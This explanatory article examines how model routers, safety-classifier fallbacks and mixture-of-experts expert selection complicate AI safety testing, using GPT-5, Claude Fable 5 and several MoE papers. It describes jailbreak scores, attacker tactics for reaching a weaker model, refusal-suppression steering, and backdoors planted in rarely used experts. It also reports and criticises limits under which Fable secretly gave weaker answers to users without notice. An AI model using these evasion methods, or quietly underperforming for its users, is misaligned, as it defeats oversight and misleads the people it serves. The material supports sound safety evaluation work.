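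Even a thorough test of the router would soon have been out of date, because OpenAI trains it continuously on signals such as when users switch models, which answers they prefer and whether answers turn out to be correct. By October, the router therefore differed slightly from the one OpenAI launched in August, even where the models behind it had stayed the same.

Outside testers concentrated on the reasoning model. OpenAI's red-teaming campaigns, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, had the stated purpose of assessing that model and involved more than 400 external testers and experts and over 5,000 hours. Microsoft's red team ran almost a million adversarial conversations with versions of it. This focus makes sense for the most dangerous capabilities, since OpenAI treated the reasoning model as high-risk in biology and chemistry, but it leaves much less evidence about the fast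 model, which answers most questions.

The router's choice may also determine which safeguards apply. OpenAI says it monitors all traffic to the reasoning model and its mini version with a classifier that picks out biology-related conversations and a second model that checks them for dangerous content. In the card, OpenAI doesn't say whether biology questions sent to the fast model get the same checks.

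A smaller model can do better than the larger one on some tests. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the mini version of the reasoning model answered only 22% correctly without web access, compared with 55% for the full model. But it also gave fewer wrong answers, 26% compared with 40%, because it declined to answer more often. It did better than the full model in simulated cyberattacks, and with hints it was the first of OpenAI's models to complete a simulated attack on an online shop. Testers therefore can't assume that every risk falls when a usage limit moves people to a smaller model.

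### From two jailbreak scores to one system

Testing each model separately reveals differences that an average would hide. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, into requests for forbidden content and had other models grade the answers. The percentages are the shares of answers that the graders judged safe.

| Type of request | Reasoning model | Fast model |
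|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| Violence | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| Sexual content | 99.5% | 96.7% |

In the first row, the unsafe shares are 0.5% and 6.6%, so the fast model failed about thirteen times as often. The formula for *F* in the previous section combines the two into a rate for the whole system, if someone knows how the router splits these prompts. OpenAI publishes no such split, so the two below are only illustrations:

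- If 10% of the prompts go to the reasoning model, the unsafe share is 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 6.6%, or about 6.0%.
- If 70% go to the reasoning model, it is 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 6.6%, or about 2.3%.

The system is more than twice as safe in the second case, although neither model has changed. Usage limits would complicate the calculation further because they add the mini models.

This calculation also assumes that the router's choice is unrelated to which prompts cause failures. Suppose 1,000 jailbreak prompts include 66 that defeat only the fast model and 5 that defeat only the reasoning model, and the router sends 500 prompts to each model. A random split would produce about 36 failures. There would be 71 failures if the router sent each of these 71 prompts to the model it defeats, and none if it sent each to the other model. The same component scores and traffic split are consistent with any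 failure rate from 0% to 7.1%. To find the real rate, OpenAI would have to run the prompts through the router and record its choices.

An attacker can also influence which model answers. They can try to get the fast model by leaving out phrases like "think hard" and making a request look simple, or use up their allowance to reach a mini model. The score of the weakest model they can reach is then a better guide to the risk from this attacker than the system's overall rate.

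### What became of the router

OpenAI withdrew part of this system within months. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that release notes dated 11 December 2025 announced the end of automatic switching to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan. These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, by default. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

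According to the same article, the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but had hurt the number of daily users because people preferred faster answers. The 7% may count users instead of requests, so it can't be used directly in the formula. Still, it suggests that free users got most of their answers from the fast model even while the router was running. A commercial decision then changed their routes again, so an evaluator who had tested ChatGPT with a free account in November would have had to repeat the work in December.

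In September 2025, OpenAI also turned to routing as a safeguard, announcing that ChatGPT would start to pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. This safeguard depends on how often the system recognises distress and how well each model responds. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides some data on response quality. On deliberately difficult conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the default model's answers were acceptable 27.3% of the time in its August version and 92.6% after an update on 3 October.

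The addendum does not report how often ChatGPT recognises distress or switches models. If ChatGPT recognised 80% of these difficult conversations and the reasoning model handled all of those well, 85.5% of the difficult conversations would get an acceptable answer with the August default model handling the rest, and 98.5% would with the October model. The update therefore made the system much less dependent on a router whose accuracy OpenAI had not published.

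### Claude's safety fallback

Anthropic's router decides mainly on safety grounds. In June 2026 the company released one new model in two configurations. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but more safeguards, went to the general public. The new safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, look for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice.

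Anthropic said fallback happens in under 5% of sessions on average. The share of requests could differ, because a session can contain one request or hundreds. The average is also a poor guide to how often a particular user will encounter fallback. At launch, Anthropic set the safeguards to catch most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, so a biologist might encounter it every day even if a novelist never does.

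Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how much the configuration matters. Anthropic ran Fable in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and reported that the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress. That result doesn't show what a user can get from the product, because in the apps Opus 4.8 would answer the same requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) makes this clear, stating that Fable performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because flagged requests fall back to that model.

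Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic published tests of the component that selects the route. The cyber evaluations just described did not involve attempts to evade the classifiers, but other tests did. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks, found no universal jailbreak (one technique that works across many requests) in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short initial test. Both groups were looking for requests that should leave the main route but don't, so their results don't show how well Opus 4.8 takes over a conversation that Fable began.

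An automated assessment of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable would be similar because it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. This inference is reasonable for requests that Fable answers itself, but weaker for conversations that change models partway through, because neither model's separate score covers the handover. Anthropic did not rely on the inference alone, since the system card also has a section on investigations of Fable with its safeguards on.

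### How the fallback works in newer models

Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, have more complicated rules. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page that covers the position in September 2026, describes what happens to a flagged request in the apps:

| Topic that a classifier flags | User chose Opus 5 | User chose Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 may answer | Opus 4.8 may answer |
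| Biology | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Development of frontier language models | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Extraction of the model's internal reasoning | Claude blocks the request | Claude blocks the request |

A person who selects Opus 5.5 can therefore get an answer from any of three models, or no answer. Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems and may block a request that Opus 5.5 has passed to it. Anthropic also plans to let signals of an account's trustworthiness influence the classifiers, which could send the same prompt from two people to different models.

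The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, material from connected services and Claude's memory of earlier conversations. If a tester asks Opus 5.5 to summarise a log file that contains code for exploiting a software flaw, the file may cause the request to go to Opus 4.8, even though the prompt is harmless. The same prompt can therefore reach different models depending on the file, so anyone who wants to repeat such a test has to keep the files and the memory as well as the prompt.

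After a switch in the apps, the conversation also stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back. Even then, the original request can trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation. If a tester puts 100 questions to Opus 5.5 in a single conversation and the tenth triggers a fallback, the older model answers that question and the 90 after it, so only nine questions test Opus 5.5. In 100 separate conversations, the same trigger would affect only one answer.

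If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation. In the API, automatic switching is off unless the developer sets it up. A blocked API request returns status code 200, which normally signals success, and the response records the refusal in a separate field that gives the reason the model stopped. A test script that checks only the status code would count the request as successful even though no model answered it.

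A classifier can also intervene after the answer has begun, so two test runs with the same pair of models can follow different routes, depending on how far the first model got. When the switch happens partway through an answer, Anthropic charges the first model's rate for the part already written and the second model's rate for the fallback answer.

### Scores with and without fallback

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how several independent evaluators handled Fable's fallbacks on flagged tasks. They took three broad approaches, and the resulting scores measure different things.

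| Treatment of a flagged task | What the score describes |
|---|---|
| Count the answer from Opus 4.8 | The product in the apps, or in the API with fallback turned on |
| Count it as a failure | The product in the API with default settings |
| Leave it out | Fable itself, on unflagged tasks only |

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. Fable ranked first with a blended score of 64.9.

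Vals AI, another testing company, published Fable's results under the first two treatments. Fable's score on the overall index barely changed, from 75.14% when fallback answers counted to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. If the two GPQA scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 gave the correct answers that make up the 37.6-point difference, which is roughly 40% of the correct answers behind the 93.18% that the leaderboard listed under Fable's name.

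On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, multi-step tasks, the evaluators separated the tasks by whether Fable's work was switched to another model. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a switch. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, passed 23.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted Fable's work to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% across both groups. The lower rate on diverted tasks doesn't prove that switching harms performance, because those tasks may be harder.

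These numbers are also hard to reconcile. The article gives a refusal rate of about 35%, which would make the combined rate about 21.0%. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks were diverted. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diversions differently, or weighted tasks differently. Without those details, the 35% is not a reliable estimate of how often Fable switched.

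Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, put the notice of a model switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. The section on audits covers methods of verifying this from outside.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards make it impossible to measure Fable's capabilities directly. A score without classifiers would describe a version the public can't use, and a score with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers. This is a good argument against treating any one score as the model's true ability, but it matters less if testers report the fallback rate, the date and the scores under each treatment, as Vals AI partly did. Developers who use the API with its default settings can then tell from the 55.56% score what to expect on science questions.

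Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days to help it detect attacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified evaluation under this condition because it did not want to expose its private questions. This reduced the independent evidence about the product.

### Limits that users could not see

Fable's original system card also described safeguards that limited its help with work on frontier language models, such as systems for training a model across many computers, without notice or fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the card's statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less effectively. The methods listed in the card were changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that shift a model's internal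 activations in a chosen direction), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of weights.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for less than 0.1% of the total, so the limits would have affected at least 30% of their requests. The proportion would be lower if they were unusually large customers.

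As the earlier calculation showed, about three in four random samples of 1,000 prompts would miss such a route. Someone who deliberately tested Fable on building training systems would have reached it easily but had trouble noticing it, because a weakened answer looks like an ordinary mediocre one. The tester would probably have concluded that Fable was bad at the task. To check this, they would have needed the same model without the limits, which the public did not have. An outside evaluator who wanted to know how much Fable could speed up AI research, which is also a safety question, could have underestimated it for the same reason.

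Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics thought the limits violated a basic expectation that a tool either does what the user asks or tells the user it won't. These critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The Interconnects article's author, who builds open models, wrote that he could not trust Fable in his own field. He accepted Anthropic's right to restrict the model but asked why it had not used a visible classifier, as it did for cybersecurity. Others suspected a commercial motive, because the limits would have slowed Anthropic's competitors.

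Interconnects also reproduces Anthropic's stated purpose, which was to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without similar safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the limits. Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible one could have a narrower target, which allowed a quick release with very few false positives.

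A notice involves a trade-off because it shows attackers as well as honest testers exactly which wording got through and which did not. Without it, neither group can map where the route begins. Anthropic could have kept the limits hidden from the public and given trusted evaluators access to a log of when the limits applied. That would have addressed the testing objection, but not the complaint that customers were paying for answers that Fable had weakened without notice.

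Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June and by the next day had told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 in the apps, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company revised the system card on 11 June. It warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The 0.03% estimate therefore applies to the abandoned design, and the visible fallback may affect a larger share of traffic.

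### Requests that went to the wrong servers

The switches described so far were deliberate. In August 2025 a routing fault sent some requests for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, to the wrong group of servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that these servers were set up for a forthcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. Short requests that ended up there got worse answers. The company's estimates of the extent vary widely with the unit and the place:

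| Where and when | Share affected |
|---|---|
| All Sonnet 4 requests, from 5 August | 0.8% |
| All Sonnet 4 requests, worst hour on 31 August | 16% |
| Claude Code users active in the period | About 30% had at least one misrouted message |
| Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% |
| Requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% |

The jump to 16% followed a routine change on 29 August to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The fault was already three weeks old, but the change sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the formula for *F*, this is an increase in the bad route's share of traffic.

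A small share of requests can also affect a large share of users. If a constant 0.8% of messages were misrouted and the server were chosen independently for each message, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had reached the wrong server, later messages in the exchange tended to go there too. For a given number of misrouted messages, stickiness affects fewer people but makes their experience worse. Some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

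Two further faults overlapped with this one. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware. On one of them, Google's TPU chips, a misconfiguration occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A separate software fault on the same chips sometimes dropped the most probable next word, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Testing the same weights on different hardware would have missed both faults, so the route in such a product has to include the server and the chip as well as the model.

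Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks failed. It normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and tries changes on a small group of users first. The evaluations missed the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. They were also noisy. If 0.8% of answers were misrouted and scored ten percentage points lower on a benchmark, the average would fall by only 0.08 points. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them to what looked like a standard change in load balancing.

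Anthropic began deploying a fix for the routing on 4 September and completed it on all platforms by 18 September, about six weeks after the fault began. It also promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one. Testing in production addresses the right problem, because a test on a correctly configured server would never have reached the faulty route. But a continuous test that reports only an average could miss a 0.8% fault again.

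### How often such faults occur

These cases aren't enough to estimate how common route-dependent faults are in deployed products. Most of the traffic figures, including the 5% of sessions, the 0.03% of traffic and all the shares in the postmortem, come from the companies themselves, and outsiders have no logs to check them against. The independent figures, such as the 8% of tasks at Artificial Analysis, come from benchmarks that contain far more science than ordinary conversations do. An 8% fallback rate on those tasks is compatible with fewer than 5% of sessions, but neither figure confirms the other.

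These cases are also unrepresentative because of how they became public. People learned of the invisible limits because Anthropic had described them in a 319-page document and somebody read it closely. The misrouting became public because enough users complained for the company to investigate, and it then chose to publish the details. A fault that users mistook for ordinary variation, at a company that publishes less, would not appear in this evidence. The evidence also doesn't show that these two well-documented companies have worse products than others.

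Most of these switches were not faults. A fallback to Opus 4.8 usually works as Anthropic designed it to, and a tester may object only that it makes the score harder to interpret. Neither company has published a failure rate, which would require a count of all routing changes over some period, including the many that caused no trouble, and a consistent way to identify those that made answers worse.

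## Experiments on experts inside a single model

Unlike with a commercial product, anyone can record every expert that runs in an open-weight MoE model. Researchers can also override the router to see how the model answers with different experts. An obvious coverage criterion for an MoE is to run every expert at least once, and these experiments help to judge it. The criterion is easy to meet, but it is informative only if behaviour depends on which experts run and if running an expert once reveals much about it.

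### How evenly models use their experts

The simplest measure of use is activation frequency, the share of a layer's selections that go to a given expert. Two other measures summarise how evenly a model spreads its work. One is the smallest number of experts that together account for 90% of activations. The other is the effective number of experts, which is the exponential of the routing entropy:

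$$E_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i a_i \ln a_i\right)$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the activation frequency of expert *i*. If a layer has four experts and uses them equally, the effective number is 4. With shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% it is about 2.6, and three experts cover 90% of activations.

*Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, October 2026) compared five models on 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts. The table gives the effective number as a percentage of the experts in a layer. The last column shows how many of a model's ten most-used experts were the same for both sets of prompts.

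| Model | Experts per layer | Effective share, harmless | Effective share, harmful | Shared top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 90% | 89% | 4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 75% | 75% | 7 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 64% | 61% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 64 | 61% | 59% | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 35% | 34% | 7 |

On a typical prompt, a layer of Mixtral therefore uses the equivalent of about seven of its eight experts, while a layer of Qwen3 uses about 45 of 128. Part of this difference may come from prompt length, because the figure is an average of per-prompt values. A 20-token prompt makes only 160 selections in a Qwen3 layer, so even a router that chose at random would use the equivalent of about 80 experts. To find which experts a whole suite neglects, a tester should pool the selections from all its prompts.

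Harmful prompts used slightly fewer experts in all five models. The number of experts that accounted for 90% of activations was lower by 2% to 7% of the model's total. But the two sets of prompts had similar patterns of expert use, with a divergence of 0.007 to 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sets came from different datasets, so topic and wording may explain some of this small difference.

Activation frequency measures how often an expert runs, not how much it affects the answer. Several teams, including Siddiky's, have found that disabling a few experts can weaken a model's refusals. Rarely used experts can matter too. In *BADMOE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) planted hidden behaviour in experts that a model seldom used for a task. Activation counts can help a tester find such experts, but running one will not reveal a behaviour that needs a secret trigger.

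### What a single expert does

Even without a planted trigger, one test reveals little about an expert, because an expert does several jobs. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the neurons inside the experts of six models. They ran chat, mathematics, medical, Chinese and programming text through each model and, for each kind of text, selected the 6.25% of neurons in every layer that contributed most to the layer's output. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

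The neurons for one subject tended to cluster in certain experts, but those experts usually also contained neurons for other subjects. A suite of mathematics problems could therefore run an expert thousands of times, enough for a coverage report to list it as covered, yet barely use the neurons that matter for medical text.

The format of a question also affected which neurons mattered most. Zhou's team found that multiple-choice questions and free-form writing on the same subject shared only 35% of their most important neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared over 60%. Multiple-choice benchmarks are popular because they are easy to mark, but a model that passes one may use largely different neurons to answer a patient's question. The study doesn't show that the answer would be worse, because it measured how much each neuron contributed, not the errors it caused.

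A finer criterion could require every expert to run on every subject in every format. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, five subjects and two formats would give 61,440 obligations. Meeting them is feasible because each token runs 384 experts across the 48 layers, but some combinations may never occur.

### Running different experts for the same token

In May 2026, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested directly whether the router's choice matters. They had four MoE models solve difficult mathematics problems and kept one correct solution per problem. Then they went through each solution token by token:

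1. They took the 32 experts that the router scored highest in one layer.
2. They added random noise to the scores and selected the top *k* again. They did this 32 times, which gave 32 alternative routes with as many experts as the standard one.
3. They ran the rest of the model on each route and recorded the probability it gave to the next token of the correct solution.

The main experiment used the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 100 problems. Yoon's team sorted the tokens by the probability of the correct solution's next token, averaged over the alternative routes.

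| | Confident (over 90%) | Ambiguous (50–90%) | Fragile (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Standard route was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability on the standard route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability on the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

For almost four in five tokens, the choice of experts made practically no difference. For the fragile tokens, the best route raised the probability by 20.4 percentage points. The increase was smaller in the first and middle layers, at 11.4 and 12.8 points, presumably because later layers can still correct a poor choice. On three other sets of difficult questions, the increase was 19 to 21 points. In the last layers of the other models, it was 11.8 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 20.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B and 24.9 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

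Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is uninformative on fragile tokens. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because they used the correct continuation to choose the best route, and the best of 33 attempts nearly always beats a typical one. If the standard route were no better or worse than the rest, it would come first about 3% of the time and in the top ten about 30% of the time. On Qwen3's fragile tokens, it came first 0.8% of the time but in the top ten 36.7% of the time. This may be because the alternatives are noisy variations on the standard route, so they produce most of the very good and very bad results, and the standard route falls in between.

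The researchers also acknowledge that some tokens in a correct solution may have been lucky choices, which would inflate the gap. They changed only one layer at a time, so they could not tell whether poor choices in several layers add up or cancel out.

The experiment still shows that behaviour can depend on which experts run, at least for a small share of tokens. At Qwen3's rate, a 200-token answer contains about 14 fragile tokens. A coverage figure that gives every token equal weight mostly describes tokens where another route would have done just as well. A tester could prioritise the places where the model is unsure of the next token, though the evidence comes from correct mathematics solutions and may not apply to behaviours such as refusal.

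### Why training doesn't compare routes

Yoon's team traces the problem to how MoE models learn. Let *C* be the model's prediction error on a token and *z<sub>j</sub>* the router's raw score for expert *j*, before the softmax. With *S*, *w*, *E* and *y* as in the earlier formula for an MoE layer, training adjusts the score according to

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} w_j \, \nabla_y C \cdot \left(E_j(x) - y\right) & \text{if } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

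The difference *E<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) − *y* is how the expert's output differs from the layer's combined output. Training raises the expert's score if moving the combined output towards the expert's output would reduce the error. But for an expert outside *S* the derivative is zero, because the model never computed that expert's output. The prediction error doesn't show whether a different set of experts would have done better on that token.

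Developers usually add a second training objective, called load balancing, which encourages the router to send more tokens to underused experts. This objective uses only the router's scores and the number of tokens each expert receives, so it would push the router in the same direction whether an alternative route gave a better or worse answer.

To test whether the models could learn to choose better routes, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, which holds roughly 0.001% of each model's parameters. They trained it on just over 2,000 correct solutions per model. When a sampled route did better than the current one on a difficult token, they raised the scores of the experts that only the better route used and lowered the scores of those that only the current route used. After training, the models ran normally, without trying several routes.

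They then had the models attempt 90 competition problems 160 times each. After retraining, both models were slightly more likely to solve a problem at least once in a given number of attempts, for most of the numbers tried. The researchers describe this as a minimal existence check, not as a way to improve routing. Their error bands reflect only the randomness of repeated attempts at these 90 problems, so the gain might not extend to others. Retraining also left plenty of room for improvement. The share of fragile tokens fell from 9.8% to 8.2%, but the gap on those tokens rose from 19.2 to 20.5 points.

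The gain was small, but it came from unchanged experts, so a developer who retrains only a router still needs to repeat the system-level tests.

### Whether refusal depends on the route

Safety testers often care most about whether a model refuses harmful requests, and researchers disagree about how much refusal depends on the route. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that safety training can take a shortcut by teaching the router to avoid the experts that produce harmful answers instead of correcting those experts.

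The paper compares ordinary safety training, which adjusts the whole model, with its own method, RASA. RASA first looks for experts that run more often on successful jailbreaks than on plain versions of the same requests. It trains only those experts to refuse while the router stays fixed, and then trains the router to treat both versions of a request alike.

To check for the shortcut, they forced each trained OLMoE model to use the original model's experts while it read the prompt, then let it choose its own while it wrote the answer. The table shows the share of answers that another language model judged harmless, for three known types of jailbreak.

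| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, original routes | RASA | RASA, original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

The two trained models look equally safe when each uses its own routes, so a standard jailbreak benchmark would not distinguish them. When the original routes are restored, the ordinarily trained model loses 38 to 46 points and the RASA model loses 4 to 6. Users can't restore the original routes, but an attacker may find prompts that have a similar effect. An attack designed to avoid the retrained experts succeeded 60% of the time against the ordinarily trained model and 12% of the time against the RASA model.

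The comparison somewhat favours RASA. Ordinary training adjusts the router and the experts together, so restoring the old routes creates a combination that never occurs in use, whereas RASA trains its experts on the old routes. But Liang and colleagues also found that ordinary training reduced the use of the suspect experts by 15–18%, which fits the shortcut explanation. The shortcut explains only part of the safety gain, though, because the ordinarily trained model was safer than the original model even on the original routes.

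Two further experiments tested whether the selected experts were responsible for the harmless answers. Returning those experts to their original state reduced the share of harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while restoring an equal number of random experts reduced it only to 92%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because RASA had never changed most of the random experts, so there was little to undo. The better test was copying the retrained experts into the original model, which raised the share from 10% to 74%. This shows that training these experts is enough to produce most of the refusals, but not that the original model's refusals came from them.

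The set of experts was also not especially small. The researchers describe it as 10–15% of each layer's experts, but report that RASA made nearly all its selections in the first four of 16 layers and none after the sixth. Their total of 234 to 265 experts would be most of the 384 in those six layers. The safety training may therefore be concentrated in the early layers more than in particular experts.

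### Evidence that routing follows the topic

In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about the router. They gave three models harmful prompts, each followed by a prepared answer that either refused or complied, and recorded which experts ran on the answer. For the same prompt, the two answers shared 7.2 to 7.9 of the eight most-used experts in each layer. Refusals of different harmful prompts shared 5.3 to 6.7. Which experts ran seemed to depend more on the subject of the request than on whether the model refused it.

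A second comparison used harmless coding and translation tasks, with and without an added instruction that made the model refuse. A divergence of 0 means identical routing.

| Change | Divergence | Shared experts, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal instruction added to coding tasks | 0.010 | 7.0 |
| Refusal instruction added to translation tasks | 0.035 | 7.7 |
| Coding tasks replaced by translation tasks, both with the refusal instruction | 0.338 | 2.9 |

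Changing the topic altered the routing about ten times as much as adding the refusal instruction to translation tasks, and over thirty times as much as adding it to coding tasks. The paper also compares harmful prompts with harmless rewrites on the same subject, such as a request for help with identity theft and one about obtaining a legal identity. The divergence within these pairs was 0.10, compared with about 0.23 for random pairs of prompts. This effect is smaller than that of changing the topic but not negligible, and the paper lists only seven such pairs.

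The results for the prepared answers also call for some caution. Zhou's paper notes that earlier studies linked routing mainly to each token's identity. A refusal and a compliant reply contain different words, so it is surprising that they run nearly the same experts. The overlap figures combine all tokens of an answer, which can hide differences at individual positions. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports largely the same comparisons and numbers, but it shares much of its team with Zhou's paper, so it is not an independent replication.

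### How much of refusal passes through the experts

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, asked how much of the refusal mechanism is inside the experts. They started from a known method that suppresses refusals by removing a pattern from a model's internal activations, namely the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. When they applied this method to the output of a whole layer in three MoE models, the models complied with 66–94% of harmful requests, depending on the model and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

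They then took the pattern from the output of a single expert. When they could choose any layer, one expert achieved 78% of the full effect on average. In the layer used for the whole-layer intervention, the best expert achieved 54%, and all the experts together achieved 61%. Much of the remaining signal probably bypasses the experts, since a layer's output also includes results from earlier layers and from attention, the part of the model that connects different positions in the text.

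The share that passes through the experts also depended on the system prompt. Interventions in that fixed place achieved 76% of the full effect without a system prompt, but only 46% with one containing safety instructions. A tester who studies a model's experts without the product's system prompt may therefore be studying a different refusal mechanism.

Marbut and colleagues also checked whether routing statistics identify the experts that matter. They looked for experts that ran at different rates on harmful and harmless prompts and compared them with randomly chosen ones. The flagged experts gave clearly better results only in GPT-OSS-20B. Without a system prompt, interventions based on flagged experts succeeded 32% of the time in that model, compared with 12% for random experts. In OLMoE, the figures were 27% and 28%.

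These statistics counted only the top-scoring expert for each token. In GPT-OSS-20B, four experts run per token, and the first has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When the researchers counted all four, most of the apparent concentration in a few "safety experts" disappeared. Logs that keep only the top expert would therefore make the experts look much more specialised than they are.

### What this means for refusal tests

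If refusal depends on particular experts, a tester should check which experts have run on harmful prompts. Running an expert only on requests for recipes or homework help doesn't show whether the model will refuse harmful prompts routed to that expert. The tester would then look for harmful prompts that reach the experts not yet covered.

If routing follows the topic, a request for malware activates much the same experts as an ordinary coding question. A suite of harmless coding tests could then cover all of those experts without testing any refusals. A better test suite would cover each topic with both harmful and harmless requests.

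The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different prompts. Zhang and Li's team compared requests in plain language, while Liang's team compared plain requests with jailbreaks, which often disguise the subject or change the wording completely. A router that follows topic and wording could send a disguised request to other experts, some of which have had little training in refusing. Zhang and Li's team also believes that a small number of experts matter for refusal, and mainly disputes that the router sends harmful requests to special experts.

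A tester could disguise each harmful request in several ways and log which experts run. The versions that reach new experts are the most useful to keep. But Marbut's results suggest that even tests that reach every expert would leave part of the refusal mechanism unexamined.

### Identical prompts in different batches

All these experiments assume that a prompt has one standard route. This may not be true on a shared server, where other requests in the same batch can affect the route.

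One cause is that some MoE designs limit how many tokens an expert can process from one batch. If an expert has room for 100 tokens and the router sends it 120, 20 skip it. Whether a user's token is dropped depends on what other people have sent in the same batch. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker could exploit dropped tokens to make a model's answers worse.

Rounding is another cause, and it doesn't require a capacity limit. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a server may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

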